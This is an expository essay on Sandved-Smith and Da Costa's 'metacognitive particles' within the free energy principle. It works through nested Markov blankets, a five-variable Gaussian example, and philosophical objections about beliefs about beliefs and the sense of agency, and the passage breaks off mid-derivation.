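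More awkwardly, without noise the two equations and the sensory path determine $\mu_1$ completely, apart from its starting value. For example, if $\dot\mu_1 = s - \mu_1$, any uncertainty about the starting value shrinks to less than 1% of its original size within five units of time. The second-order belief then collapses onto a single value of $\mu_1$, which is the true value if the synchronisation map exists. Such a particle would be certain about its own lower-level beliefs and always right about them, unlike the students who stopped studying too early. Adding noise back to the lower paths alone would restore some uncertainty, and the blanket would still hold because $\mu_2$ would remain a function of the sensory path.

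### A particle inside a particle

For active metacognition, the interior of the particle contains a second, smaller particle. The outer particle has senses $s_1$, actions $a_1$ and lower internal paths $\mu_1$. The inner one has its own senses $s_2$, actions $a_2$ and internal paths $\mu_2$. With $b_1 = (s_1, a_1)$ and $b_2 = (s_2, a_2)$, the internal part of the system obeys

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\mu_1 &= f(b_1, \mu_1, b_2) + w \\
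\dot s_2 &= f(\mu_1, b_2) + w \\
\dot a_2 &= f(b_2, \mu_2) + w \\
\dot\mu_2 &= f(b_2, \mu_2) + w
\end{aligned}$$

where each line has its own flow and its own noise. This is the sparse coupling of a cell in its fluid, moved one level inwards. The lower paths $\mu_1$ now play the part of the fluid. They act on the inner senses but not on $\mu_2$, and $\mu_2$ acts on the inner actions but not on $\mu_1$. Neither the outer senses nor the outside world appears in the last three lines, so whatever reaches the inner particle has to come through $\mu_1$.

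With two blankets in place, the definition of a belief applies twice:

$$Q_{\mu_1}(\eta) = P(\eta \mid s_1, a_1), \qquad Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1) = P(\mu_1 \mid s_2, a_2)$$

As before, each equation describes the most likely internal path given the relevant blanket. No mean-field assumption is needed this time, because $\mu_1$ alone encodes the entire belief about the world.

This arrangement resembles the one Nelson and Narens proposed for human memory, with the inner senses doing the monitoring and the inner actions doing the control. A passive particle has no separate channel for control, so Nelson and Narens would not have counted it as metacognitive.

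Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also distinguish metacognition by how much of the first-order belief, the particle's belief about the world, it covers. Metacognition is comprehensive when the higher paths encode beliefs about all the parameters of that belief, and partial when they cover only some, such as the mean but not the precision. A passive particle's metacognition can only be partial, because its higher paths are among the parameters of its belief about the world and encode no belief about themselves. An active particle's metacognition can be either. Even comprehensive metacognition covers only the lower level, and beliefs about $\mu_2$ require further levels of nesting.

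### Mental action

To show what the inner actions can do, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa take the case where the belief about the world is Gaussian:

$$Q_{\mu_1}(\eta) = \mathcal N\big(\eta;\ m(\mu_1),\ \Pi(\mu_1)\big)$$

Here the second entry is the precision, and both parameters are functions of the lower paths. Since $a_2$ acts on $\mu_1$, it can change the mean, the precision or both. This creates a loop in which an inner action changes $\mu_1$, that change affects the inner senses, the inner senses update $\mu_2$, and $\mu_2$ sets the next inner action. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use the term "mental action" for such a change to the parameters of a lower-level belief.

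They treat precision as a stand-in for attention, following a simulation by Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021) in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, because a signal has more influence on what one believes when it is more precise or when one pays attention to it. Suppose the traveller's friend is speaking on a bad line, so that the words "ten forty" have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the same as the memory of 10:20. The traveller should then expect the train at 10:30, with a precision of 0.02. If concentrating on the voice cuts its standard deviation to 5 minutes, the estimate moves to 10:36 and its precision rises to 0.05. Attention here raises the precision of the evidence, which in turn raises the precision of the resulting belief, the quantity described by the equation above.

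Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, had already associated introspective attention with the deployment of precision. They proposed that whether people notice their perceptions as perceptions or look straight through them to the world depends on expected precision.

Philosophers usually mean something richer by mental action. *The Problem of Mental Action* gives the examples of deliberately focusing on an object and consciously drawing a conclusion. It characterises mental actions as goal-directed, able to be stopped midway, and accompanied by a sense of effort and of being in control. In a 2018 commentary on that work, Pezzulo notes that mental actions, unlike physical ones, do not directly change the external environment.

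The formal version captures Pezzulo's point exactly, because $a_2$ does not appear in the equation for the external paths. Its substitute for goals is expected free energy, which Friston and colleagues break down into expected cost minus expected information gain. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa expect the inner particle to look as if it selects mental actions that minimise this quantity, so it would appear to favour those that lead to preferred and informative inner sensations. Effort and the sense of control have no counterpart in the equations at this stage. If a chemical on the right boundary adjusted how strongly some neurons respond, its effect would therefore count as a mental action, whether or not anyone felt it.

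### An example with five variables

Neither paper on metacognitive particles works through any numbers. The example below is an original calculation, which applies the formulas of Da Costa and colleagues for Gaussian steady states twice over. It therefore concerns states at one moment instead of whole paths. There are five variables in a chain: the external state $\eta$, the outer blanket $b_1$, the lower internal state $\mu_1$, the inner blanket $b_2$ and the higher internal state $\mu_2$. Each is directly linked only to its neighbours:

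$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
\Sigma = \frac16 \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 8 & 6 & 4 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 & 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 & 8 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both blankets follow from the zeros in the precision matrix $\Pi$. Once $b_1$ is known, $\eta$ is independent of everything to its right in the chain, and once $b_2$ is known, $\mu_2$ is independent of everything to its left.

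For the first-order belief, take the outer blanket as given. In a Gaussian with mean zero, the expected value of one variable given another is their covariance, divided by the variance of the known variable, times its value. The expected external state is therefore $b_1/2$, and the expected lower state is $3b_1/4$. The external state is on average two thirds of the lower one, and its variance given $b_1$ is $1/2$. So $\mu_1$ encodes

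$$Q_{\mu_1}(\eta) = \mathcal N\big(\tfrac23\mu_1,\ \tfrac12\big)$$

with the variance, rather than the precision, as the second entry.

For the second-order belief, take the inner blanket as given. The expected lower state is $3b_2/4$ and the expected higher state is $b_2/2$, a ratio of 1.5. The variance of $\mu_1$ given $b_2$ is $3/2 - 3/4 = 3/4$, so $\mu_2$ encodes

$$Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1) = \mathcal N\big(\tfrac32\mu_2,\ \tfrac34\big)$$

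The system's estimate of the external state is $\tfrac23\mu_1$. Under the second-order belief, this estimate has mean $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac32\mu_2 = \mu_2$ and variance $\tfrac49 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac13$. If $\mu_2 = 1$, for example, the higher state encodes a belief about the system's estimate of $\eta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation of about 0.58.

A second-order belief is different from a belief about $\eta$ itself. An inner blanket of $b_2 = 2$ makes $\mu_2 = 1$ the most likely higher state, but the best guess at $\eta$ from that blanket is only 0.5. The lower state fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the world, so the system's estimate tends to be more extreme than the facts warrant. The second-order belief correctly describes the estimate the system is likely to have rather than the one it ought to have.

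The second-order belief can also be wrong, because the higher state has noise of its own that the encoded variance of 1/3 leaves out. Over time, the actual gap between $\mu_2$ and the system's estimate has a variance of 5/6, so its standard deviation is 0.91 rather than the encoded 0.58. The system is therefore overconfident about its own estimates, by an amount a psychologist could measure. Because its second-order belief can be wrong in this way, the example does better than the noiseless passive particle.

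It also exposes a tension in the idea of mental action. The definition requires the most likely $\mu_1$ to encode the correct posterior given the outer blanket, regardless of the states further in. In the chain, the expected lower state given both blankets is $(b_1 + b_2)/2$, so the system's estimate is $(b_1 + b_2)/3$ on average, while the correct estimate is $b_1/2$. The two agree when $b_2 = b_1/2$, which is the expected value of the inner blanket given the outer one. Any other value of the inner blanket moves the first-order belief away from the correct answer.

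So by the theory's own standard, an inner action that follows entirely from the state of the outer boundary is part of how the system arrives at the posterior, while a spontaneous one introduces an error. A mental action can improve on that posterior only through the outer boundary, for example by leading the person to turn towards the speaker and get better data. This limit doesn't apply to models in which the designer specifies the beliefs, because the higher level can then be free to set the precision.

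The matrix also reads the same from either end, so every belief in the chain has a mirror image. The lower state encodes a belief about the higher state with mean $\tfrac23\mu_1$ and variance $1/2$, the same as its belief about the world. This is the mutual modelling that Nelson and Narens ruled out. The external state $\eta$ also has the same relation to $\mu_1$ as the higher state $\mu_2$ does, so the statistics alone don't justify calling only $\mu_2$ a belief about a belief. The definition has to rely on $\mu_2$ being inside the particle and $\eta$ being outside it. Friston and colleagues argue that real noiseless particles break this symmetry because the world around them is noisy.

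### Why this system cannot monitor its own confidence

As in the three-variable cell, the variance of the first-order belief is fixed, so the higher state can track what the system estimates but not how sure it is. Any mental action in such a system could likewise raise or lower the estimate but could not make the belief more or less certain. The link to attention depends on being able to change that certainty.

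Changing the numbers in the matrix would not make the system metacognitive. Replacing states with paths would not either, as long as the flow is linear and the noise has a fixed strength. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, is a familiar example. In a linear system, the filter's uncertainty can change with time, but one could compute those changes before taking any measurements.

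Much of what people call metacognition concerns confidence. The doubt that makes the traveller turn to the phone and the feeling of having learned a list well enough are both changes in precision. To monitor confidence, a system needs a first-order belief whose precision varies with its internal state, which requires either a nonlinear flow or noise whose strength depends on the system's state.

A small example shows how a nonlinear system could do it. Suppose that the blanket $b$ determines the external state only up to the distribution

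$$p(\eta \mid b) \propto \exp\!\big(b\eta - \tfrac12\eta^2 - \tfrac14\eta^4\big)$$

The fourth power makes this non-Gaussian. A common way to handle such a distribution is the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak. As *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* explains, the variance of that Gaussian depends on the curvature at the mean. The peak lies where $\eta + \eta^3 = b$, and the curvature of the surprisal there, which becomes the precision, is $1 + 3\eta^2$. When $b = 0$, the approximate belief has mean 0 and precision 1. When $b = 2$, it has mean 1 and precision 4. (The approximation overstates the change. The exact variance falls from 0.47 to 0.31, not from 1 to 0.25.)

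If a lower state $\mu_1$ encodes the position of the peak, then a higher state that gives equal probability to $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_1 = 1$ also gives equal probability to a vague belief and a sharp one. The system can therefore be uncertain about its own confidence. But with one internal variable, each estimate has a fixed confidence, so an estimate of 0 is always vague and an estimate of 1 is always sharp. The traveller, however, can come to doubt the memory of 10:20 without remembering a different time. To model that, $\mu_1$ needs at least two components, so that the mean $m(\mu_1)$ and the precision $\Pi(\mu_1)$ can vary separately, which the notation of Sandved-Smith and Da Costa permits.

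Earlier work in this literature already treats precision as dependent on the system's state. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) relates the variance of the encoded belief to the curvature of the surprisal, and *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) writes precision explicitly as a function of sensory and internal states. When Friston and colleagues suggested that creatures aware of their own agency might need beliefs about precision, they connected this with models in which the strength of the noise depends on the state. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave this dependence out of their equations. They add the noise to the flow and describe it as usually stationary, so any variation in precision has to come from the flow itself.

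### Has anyone shown that such particles exist?

So far, the condition under which the encoded belief exists is known only for linear flows, where confidence cannot respond to evidence. In a footnote on strange particles, Friston and colleagues say that Lemma 2.1 of Da Costa and colleagues gives this condition. For nonlinear flows, which include the systems that could monitor their confidence, they expect that a suitable map will exist in many systems. Both papers on metacognitive particles cite this discussion for the claim that passive second-order beliefs exist in a large class of particles.

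Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have closed the gap. Both originators of the proposal co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (Da Costa, Seth and colleagues), which was first posted in 2024 and has since been revised to cite work from 2026. According to its appendix, researchers have precise conditions only for simple classes of stationary processes and for some specific systems. The appendix also places both papers on metacognitive particles among those on more complex systems, for which much remains to be derived.

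In existing simulations, the modeller supplies the beliefs, as Kenny does, instead of deriving them from the dynamics. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa cite one, a 2021 model of emotion by Casper Hesp and colleagues, as an example of a passive metacognitive particle. It can show what second-order beliefs would do, but not that they arise from a flow with the required structure.

The same is true of more recent models. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025) describes an agent that makes higher-order inferences about the parameters of its own model. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) studies agents uncertain about the precision of their own prior beliefs, and calls the wider implications for Bayesian mechanics conjectural.

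*Recognizing Mind Wandering* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) comes closer to the picture of nested particles. Kavi and colleagues simulate a meditator in three layers. A monitoring signal sets how much weight a distraction carries as evidence that attention has lapsed, and halving the signal halves the weight. The layers exchange information through interfaces modelled on Markov blankets, but Kavi and colleagues caution that the nested outlines in their diagram have not been shown to be boundaries of conditional independence. The monitoring signal is also a single number that follows a rule, not a distribution over the parameters of another belief.

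A direct demonstration would have to start with the equations for a nested particle, including a nonlinear flow in which the lower paths can change both the mean and the precision of the belief they encode. The next steps would be to simulate the system many times, check that each blanket separates the variables it should, and test whether the most likely higher path determines the distribution of the lower paths given the inner blanket. An ordinary computer could do this for a system with seven variables.

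## Is a state that tracks another state's parameters a belief about a belief?

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa defend the phrase "beliefs about beliefs" on the grounds that a belief's parameters describe it completely. Their argument assumes that we know how to interpret the parameters. The traveller's memory of the train has the parameters 20 and 0.01. We can read these as a belief about a departure time only if we know that they are the mean and precision of a Gaussian over minutes after ten o'clock. Without that knowledge, they could equally describe a belief about the temperature of a bath. In the theory, the map from the lower state $\mu_1$ to the belief $Q_{\mu_1}(\eta)$ supplies the interpretation. The theorist has this map, but it is less clear that the higher state $\mu_2$ has it.

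### What the higher state is about

The five-variable chain shows how little the higher state depends on the key. Let the external state $\eta$ be the temperature of a fluid, measured as a deviation from normal. The lower state encodes an estimate of $\tfrac23\mu_1$, so a value of 1.5 encodes the belief that the fluid is about 1 degree warmer than usual. If the matrix entry that links the temperature to the outer blanket had the opposite sign, warmth would lower the blanket variable instead of raising it, and the lower state would encode an estimate of $-\tfrac23\mu_1$. The same value of 1.5 would then encode the belief that the fluid is about 1 degree colder than usual.

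The joint distribution of the four variables inside the particle depends only on the square of that entry, so it stays the same. The higher state therefore encodes the same distribution over $\mu_1$ as before, even though the first-order belief has reversed.

Philosophers distinguish believing something *of* a thing from believing it of the thing under a certain description. A bus passenger who thinks the woman across the aisle looks tired can have a belief about the mayor without knowing that she is the mayor. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's argument establishes that the higher state has a belief of this kind, about something that is in fact a belief.

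One could reply that this is enough. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. Burge (1988), in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*, added that thoughts about one's own thoughts depend on surroundings in the same way. If moving to a different planet changes what someone means by "water", it also changes what they mean by "I am thinking that water is wet". By analogy, the higher state's belief would switch from "the estimate is warm" to "the estimate is cold" without any internal change. But in Burge's cases, the person thinks the first-order thought as part of thinking the second-order one. The higher state contains no copy of the first-order belief, only a distribution over the variable that carries it.

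A stricter standard would require the higher state to carry information about whether the lower belief is right. The chain contains this information because the system's estimates tend to be too extreme. For example, when the inner blanket $b_2$ is 2, the estimate is expected to be 0.5 degrees too high, give or take 0.87. The rule that assigns beliefs to internal states also lets $\mu_2$ encode a belief about this error, with an expected value of $\mu_2/2$.

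However, this makes it too easy to attribute an appraisal to a system. If we reverse the sign of the outer link again, "too high" becomes "too low", yet $\mu_2$ and everything it acts on behave as before. It is hard to say that a system makes an appraisal if the appraisal's content makes no difference to anything the system does.

### Metacognition without the concept of belief

Philosophers call a representation of a representation a metarepresentation, and they disagree about whether metacognition requires one. Much of the dispute concerns animals. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges whether a pattern is dense or sparse, and can decline a trial. Monkeys tend to decline when the pattern is close to the border between the two.

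Carruthers (2008), in *Meta-cognition in Animals*, argues that such behaviour needs only first-order states. Suppose a monkey gets 10 drops of juice for a right answer, none for a wrong answer and 7 for declining. It does best to answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.7. That probability is about the pattern on the screen, so the monkey needs only a belief that comes in degrees, not a belief about its own belief. For Carruthers, real metacognition involves attributing mental states to oneself, which people do with the same faculty they use to interpret others.

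Proust agrees that the monkeys probably do not attribute mental states to themselves, but denies that metacognition requires them to. In *Metacognition and Metarepresentation* (2007), Proust lists features that separate metacognition from metarepresentation. Metacognition has a direct causal link to the process it evaluates, so people have to try to remember a name to feel whether it will come. Metarepresentation has no such link, so people can think about a stranger's beliefs. They can also embed those beliefs in further beliefs ("she thinks that he thinks...") and combine the result with any other thought.

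The physical definition does not fully match either Proust's position or Carruthers's. Like Proust's account, it does not require a concept of belief, and the inner particle's senses do have a direct causal link to the lower paths. But it also allows any number of levels, which Proust regards as a mark of metarepresentation. As in Carruthers's account, acting sensibly under uncertainty is not enough for metacognition. A monkey that declines a trial because its first-order belief has a probability of 0.6 is metacognitive under the definition only if some other part of its brain tracks the states that carry the 0.6. The juice experiment cannot establish whether this tracking occurs, since monkeys with and without it could decline the same trials.

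Nicholas Shea's position is probably the closest match. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-Representational* (2014), he argues that some very simple brain signals represent the content of other representations. If an animal expects 3 drops of juice and receives 5, certain neurons signal a difference of +2, and the animal's expectation rises. On Shea's account, this signal involves no concept of expectation, and it is correct only if the reward exceeded what another state represented as likely.

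Shea's example also passes the test that the chain failed. The error signal compares the expectation with what happened, so its correctness depends on what the expectation represents. The correctness of $Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)$, by contrast, depends only on the value of $\mu_1$, whatever $\mu_1$ encodes. To count as metarepresentation in Shea's sense, a metacognitive particle would need a higher state that responds to how well the lower belief matches the world. The passive particle is in principle closer to this than the nested one, because its higher paths encode a joint belief about the world, the particle's actions and the lower paths.

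### Does a probability of a probability add anything?

Statisticians have an older reason to doubt second-order beliefs. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) considered letting people assign probabilities to their own probabilities, and rejected the idea. Someone who gives equal weight to a 0.2 and a 0.6 chance of rain can average them to get 0.4. The decision to take an umbrella then depends only on that average, so the extra level adds nothing. Savage also saw no good reason to stop at the second level.

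Two coins illustrate the limits of the averaging argument. Coin A is known to be fair. Coin B comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads is worth 50p for either coin, so the uncertainty about coin B's bias doesn't matter for a single bet.

If each coin lands heads once, a ticket on the next toss of coin A is still worth 50p, but the probability that coin B favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its ticket is now worth 82p ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$). For someone who may call either heads or tails, watching coin B land once before betting is therefore worth 32p, and watching coin A is worth nothing. The same average can go with very different reasons to seek information, as with the traveller who phones a friend.

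A follower of Savage could still object that the second-order distribution is over the coin's bias, which is a fact about the coin. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had shown in the 1930s that even the bias is unnecessary. If the order of the tosses doesn't affect their probability, a distribution over biases is equivalent to a set of first-order probabilities for sequences of tosses. For instance, two heads in a row have a probability of 0.25 with coin A and 0.41 with coin B. The coin example shows that the structure of a person's uncertainty matters, but not that the person needs beliefs about beliefs.

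The case is different when the uncertain quantity is a degree of belief. The usual link between the levels is Miller's principle, after the philosopher David Miller, who presented a version of it as a paradox in 1966:

$$P\big(A \mid p(A) = r\big) = r$$

Here $p$ is the probability one is uncertain about, and $P$ is the probability one assigns given $p$. Someone who learns that $p(A)$ is 0.3 should give $A$ a probability of 0.3. Skyrms (1980), in *Higher Order Degrees of Belief*, defended second-order probabilities on the grounds that people can be unsure of their own degrees of belief, and used them to describe how those degrees change. Gaifman (1986), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, developed a formal theory in which $p$ can belong to an expert, or to oneself at a better-informed time. Miller's principle then amounts to deferring to the expert, and it also justifies Savage's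 averaging.

In the five-variable chain, the higher level should not defer to the lower, because the lower level's estimates are too extreme. When the inner blanket is at 2, averaging the possible first-order beliefs gives a mean temperature of 1 degree with a variance of 0.83, but the correct mean is 0.5 degrees and the correct variance is 0.75. A belief about the system's estimate therefore cannot replace a belief about the temperature, and someone who bet on beliefs averaged in Savage's way would lose money.

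Without noise, however, if the lower path is always the most likely one and the synchronisation map exists, the lower path encodes the correct posterior and Miller's principle holds exactly. Savage's objection is therefore strongest against the noiseless particles that most concern Friston and colleagues. In those particles, a second-order belief may help predict what the system will think or do next, but only its average matters for predicting the present state of the world. In noisy particles, the higher level can also correct errors in the lower one.

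### The fluid's belief about the cell

The formula for a second-order belief doesn't specify which side of the boundary the believer is on. Because the original chain reads the same from either end, the temperature of the fluid also encodes a distribution over the lower state:

$$Q_\eta(\mu_1) = \mathcal N\big(\tfrac32\eta,\ \tfrac34\big)$$

This is the same belief that $\mu_2$ encodes, with $\eta$ in place of $\mu_2$. If the fluid is 1 degree warmer than usual, the fluid encodes the belief that $\mu_1$ is 1.5, the value at which $\mu_1$ encodes an estimate of 1 degree. The fluid thus has a belief about what the cell believes about the fluid.

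Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept the general point. They write that boundaries are symmetrical, so a particle's environment is also an agent that models the particle. They also suggest that nature infers how best to dissipate the energy held in organised things. They don't discuss metacognition, but if the environment models a particle's internal states, and those states encode beliefs, then Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's argument implies that the environment's model is a belief about beliefs.

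We could exclude the fluid by requiring that metacognition concern one's *own* beliefs, so that only states inside the particle count. This fits how the word is used, since a person who guesses what a friend is thinking isn't engaged in metacognition. But the fluid would still have a capacity for mindreading, which is no easier to accept. The answer would also depend on which side we call the inside. The chain has a blanket at $b_2$ as well as at $b_1$. If we take $b_2$ as the outer boundary, then $\eta$, $b_1$ and $\mu_1$ are inside and $\mu_2$ is the outside world. The same five variables now form a metacognitive particle whose self-monitoring part is the temperature of the fluid.

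Adding a requirement of control does not help either, because the outside acts on $\mu_1$ through the particle's senses, just as $\mu_2$ acts on it through the inner actions $a_2$. For example, a warm afternoon changes the cell's estimate at least as effectively as a mental action does.

Friston and colleagues have a more substantial reply. Conservative particles, whose own states are free of noise, break the statistical symmetry between inside and outside as long as the world around them is noisy. Such a particle's actions look as if they pursue preferred sensations and resolve uncertainty, whereas the outside world's behavior doesn't. The two sides also differ in what they encode. The particle always holds the belief that the theory assigns to it, because its actual internal path is always the most likely one, but the environment holds the corresponding belief only on average, because the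 actual external path is almost never the most likely one.

But a belief is defined in terms of the most likely path, and the environment still has one. Removing the particle's noise even sharpens the environment's belief, because the history of the outer blanket then determines the lower path completely, apart from its starting value. If the synchronisation map also exists in the outward direction, the most likely external path encodes a belief about what the particle believes that is both certain and correct. The inner particle may remain unsure, because its own senses need not pick up everything about $\mu_1$. The reply also doesn't help with nested particles as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa first define them, because that definition includes noise on every variable.

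Another option is to consider what produces the boundary. Unlike the fluid, a cell builds and repairs its own boundary, the membrane. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that the same kind of probabilistic description may fit pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms, and that we cannot tell from such a description which systems produce their own boundaries. For them, the biologically relevant organisation is one that regenerates itself and can fail. This criterion would exclude the fluid, but it would also make the theory less general, since many things that keep a Markov blanket for a time do nothing to produce it.

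### Is the belief in the system or in the description?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, doubt that the mathematics can identify a system's inside at all. They distinguish two things called Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket", the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, is a feature of a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. They argue that much of the literature moves from the first to the second without justification.

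They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the difficulty. Either a tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. The standard procedure for finding a variable's blanket collects its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Applied to the motor command, this procedure puts the hammer in the blanket, as part of the patient's sensory boundary. Adding detail to the model, such as the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, would move the blanket. There is always a closer cause, so the location of the boundary depends partly on where the modeller stops adding detail.

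The same problem affects Friston's 2013 simulation of how a boundary might emerge from a "primordial soup" of particles. Friston chose the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states, then used a network of electrochemical influences to identify their blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this network omits the simulation's Newtonian forces, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different network.

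They conclude that there are two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, an organism uses a model of its surroundings, and scientists try to work out what that model is. In *inference within a model*, the scientist represents the organism and its surroundings together as a network, and treats the blanket in that network as the organism's real boundary. The second programme needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply. A researcher can avoid those premises by treating blankets only as useful descriptions, but then blankets cannot be used to settle where a mind begins.

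Sandved-Smith and Da Costa are doing inference within a model. Their nested particles need a second real boundary inside the first, and there may be no membrane to mark it. They mention procedures for finding nested blankets in brain imaging data, but Bruineberg and colleagues observe that the best-fitting model depends on the data. Functional MRI measures blocks of tissue and cannot show the firing of individual neurons, so the number of metacognitive levels that researchers find in a brain could depend on the scanner they use.

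Some commentators looked for a middle way. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between its two sides. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". A creature has to represent its boundary, and how it relates to the world, to work out the consequences of its own actions. If so, the boundary is part of what a self-aware creature believes, whereas Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require the boundary to exist before there can be any beliefs.

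Friston usually says that a system behaves "as if" it were inferring. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he uses the phrase to signal a mathematical equivalence that permits more than one interpretation, not to admit that the inference is a fiction. He compares this to how an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity and describe its motion exactly at that scale, although someone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. In the same way, according to Friston, an inference can describe the dynamics of large groups of neurons exactly at a suitable scale.

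If "these neurons settle into their most likely path" and "these neurons infer the temperature" describe the same motion, we can't use a recording to decide which interpretation is right. This matters more for second-order beliefs than for first-order ones, because the two descriptions have to be equivalent at both levels, and the scale that suits the lower level may not suit the higher.

Ramstead and colleagues, in a version revised in June 2025, answer the charge that the theory confuses the map with the territory. They separate the scientist's model, a joint distribution over the whole system, from the beliefs that the system's internal states encode. They argue that the free energy principle is a map of the part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map, so it does not confuse the two. They add that the principle is mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy inference, a standard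 method for finding the least biased distribution that fits given constraints. They conclude that the principle gives the optimal model of a system, given what we know.

The first part of this defence succeeds, but only with a very thin notion of belief. For Ramstead and colleagues, anything we can model as estimating a quantity represents that quantity, and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's argument then easily succeeds, since $\mu_2$ estimates the parameters of an estimator, but the fluid also does this. The appeal to maximum entropy doesn't help us choose the boundary, because the method is optimal only relative to the constraints the scientist supplies. Ramstead and colleagues say that specifying the model is often far from trivial.

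Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, propose a way to separate what is in the system from what is in the description. Their subject is consciousness, but their criteria apply to any property that is supposed to depend on computation. The property must survive any renaming of the system's variables, and it must affect how the system responds when someone intervenes on it. They accept that labels are arbitrary, since one can read the same voltage trace as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. But a choice of boundaries and variables can be wrong, because it predicts the effects of interventions, and those effects may not appear.

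Ma and Kanai apply the criteria to Beautiful Loop, a theory of consciousness based on active inference that Friston co-wrote. The circuits of a machine running such a model obey physical laws whatever anyone calls their states. But the theory is about beliefs, so whether those states are beliefs must depend on the dynamics and not on the modeller's choice. They regard it as an open empirical question whether any active inference system meets this condition.

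Metacognitive particles have a better claim than most models in this literature to have beliefs whose content doesn't depend on the theorist's interpretation. Once the variables are chosen, the joint distribution determines which belief each internal state encodes. The weak point is the choice of variables. Suppose an experimenter's electrodes record the sum and difference of $\mu_1$ and $b_2$ instead of each separately. Both recorded variables are then directly linked to $\mu_2$, so no inner blanket separates $\mu_2$ from a lower-level belief. The system no longer meets the definition of metacognitive, even though no information has been lost.

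Interventions could give a reason to prefer one set of variables. If the inner blanket is real, holding it fixed and disturbing the lower paths should produce no response in the higher ones. Another experiment could test what the higher state is about by reversing the link between a system's senses and the world. Goggles that turn the visual world upside down do this to people, who adapt over days to the new relation between what they see and where things are. A higher level that treated the lower states as beliefs about the world should likewise come to respond to them differently as their errors accumulated, but the higher state in the five-variable chain never would.

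## Does knowing that one acts require beliefs about beliefs?

Friston and colleagues imagine a fish that hunts for food without knowing that it hunts. The fish is a strange particle, so it has to infer the beating of its tail from the same sensations it uses to infer the current. When it expects to drift towards food, its muscles reflexively produce the sensations it expects. This makes the expectation come true, and the fish attributes its movement to the water.

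In a particle without internal noise, the sensory path leaves almost no uncertainty about what the particle does. The fish's belief about its tail is therefore nearly certain and, if the synchronisation map exists, correct. The fish knows that the tail is beating, but not that it is causing the movement.

Friston and colleagues also simulate an arm that writes. The system's internal states predict the sensations from the joints as the finger moves from point to point, and the arm moves to cancel any error. They then show the system the writing without any sensation from the joints, as if it were watching someone else. During writing, one internal state responds to down-strokes but not up-strokes. It responds the same way during watching, after a slight delay, so it represents a down-stroke but not who is making it.

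### From internal paths to actions

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that a strange particle with only one level can never recognise itself as the author of its actions. To do so, it would need to believe that its actions depend on its internal paths. It has beliefs about the outside world and about its actions, but none about its internal paths, so it cannot have beliefs about how its actions depend on them. A higher level could, because it has beliefs about the lower internal paths $\mu_1$. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that a belief about how the actions $a_1$ depend on $\mu_1$ is the particle's sense of agency, and conclude that metacognition is necessary for this sense, though not for acting.

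The conclusion follows if a sense of agency is a belief about one's own internal paths. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which some psychological accounts do not assume.

The mathematical version uses a nested particle with no noise on any of its own variables. It starts from the strange particle's belief about the world and its own actions, then averages over the world:

$$Q_{\mu_1}(a_1) = \int Q_{\mu_1}(\eta, a_1)\, d\eta = P(a_1 \mid s_1)$$

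For the fish, this is a belief about what its tail is doing, whatever the current may be doing. The next step multiplies this by the higher level's belief about the lower paths:

$$Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1, a_1) = Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)\, Q_{\mu_1}(a_1) \approx P(\mu_1, a_1 \mid s_2, a_2)$$

This joint distribution is the proposed sense of agency. A particle with no sense of agency would treat its internal paths and its actions as independent, so the joint distribution would equal $Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)\,Q_{\mu_2}(a_1)$, where $Q_{\mu_2}(a_1)$ is the belief about action averaged over $\mu_1$. The strength of felt agency is the divergence between the two, which is the mutual information between $\mu_1$ and $a_1$ under the higher level's belief. Both distributions contain the factor $Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)$, which cancels and leaves an average log ratio:

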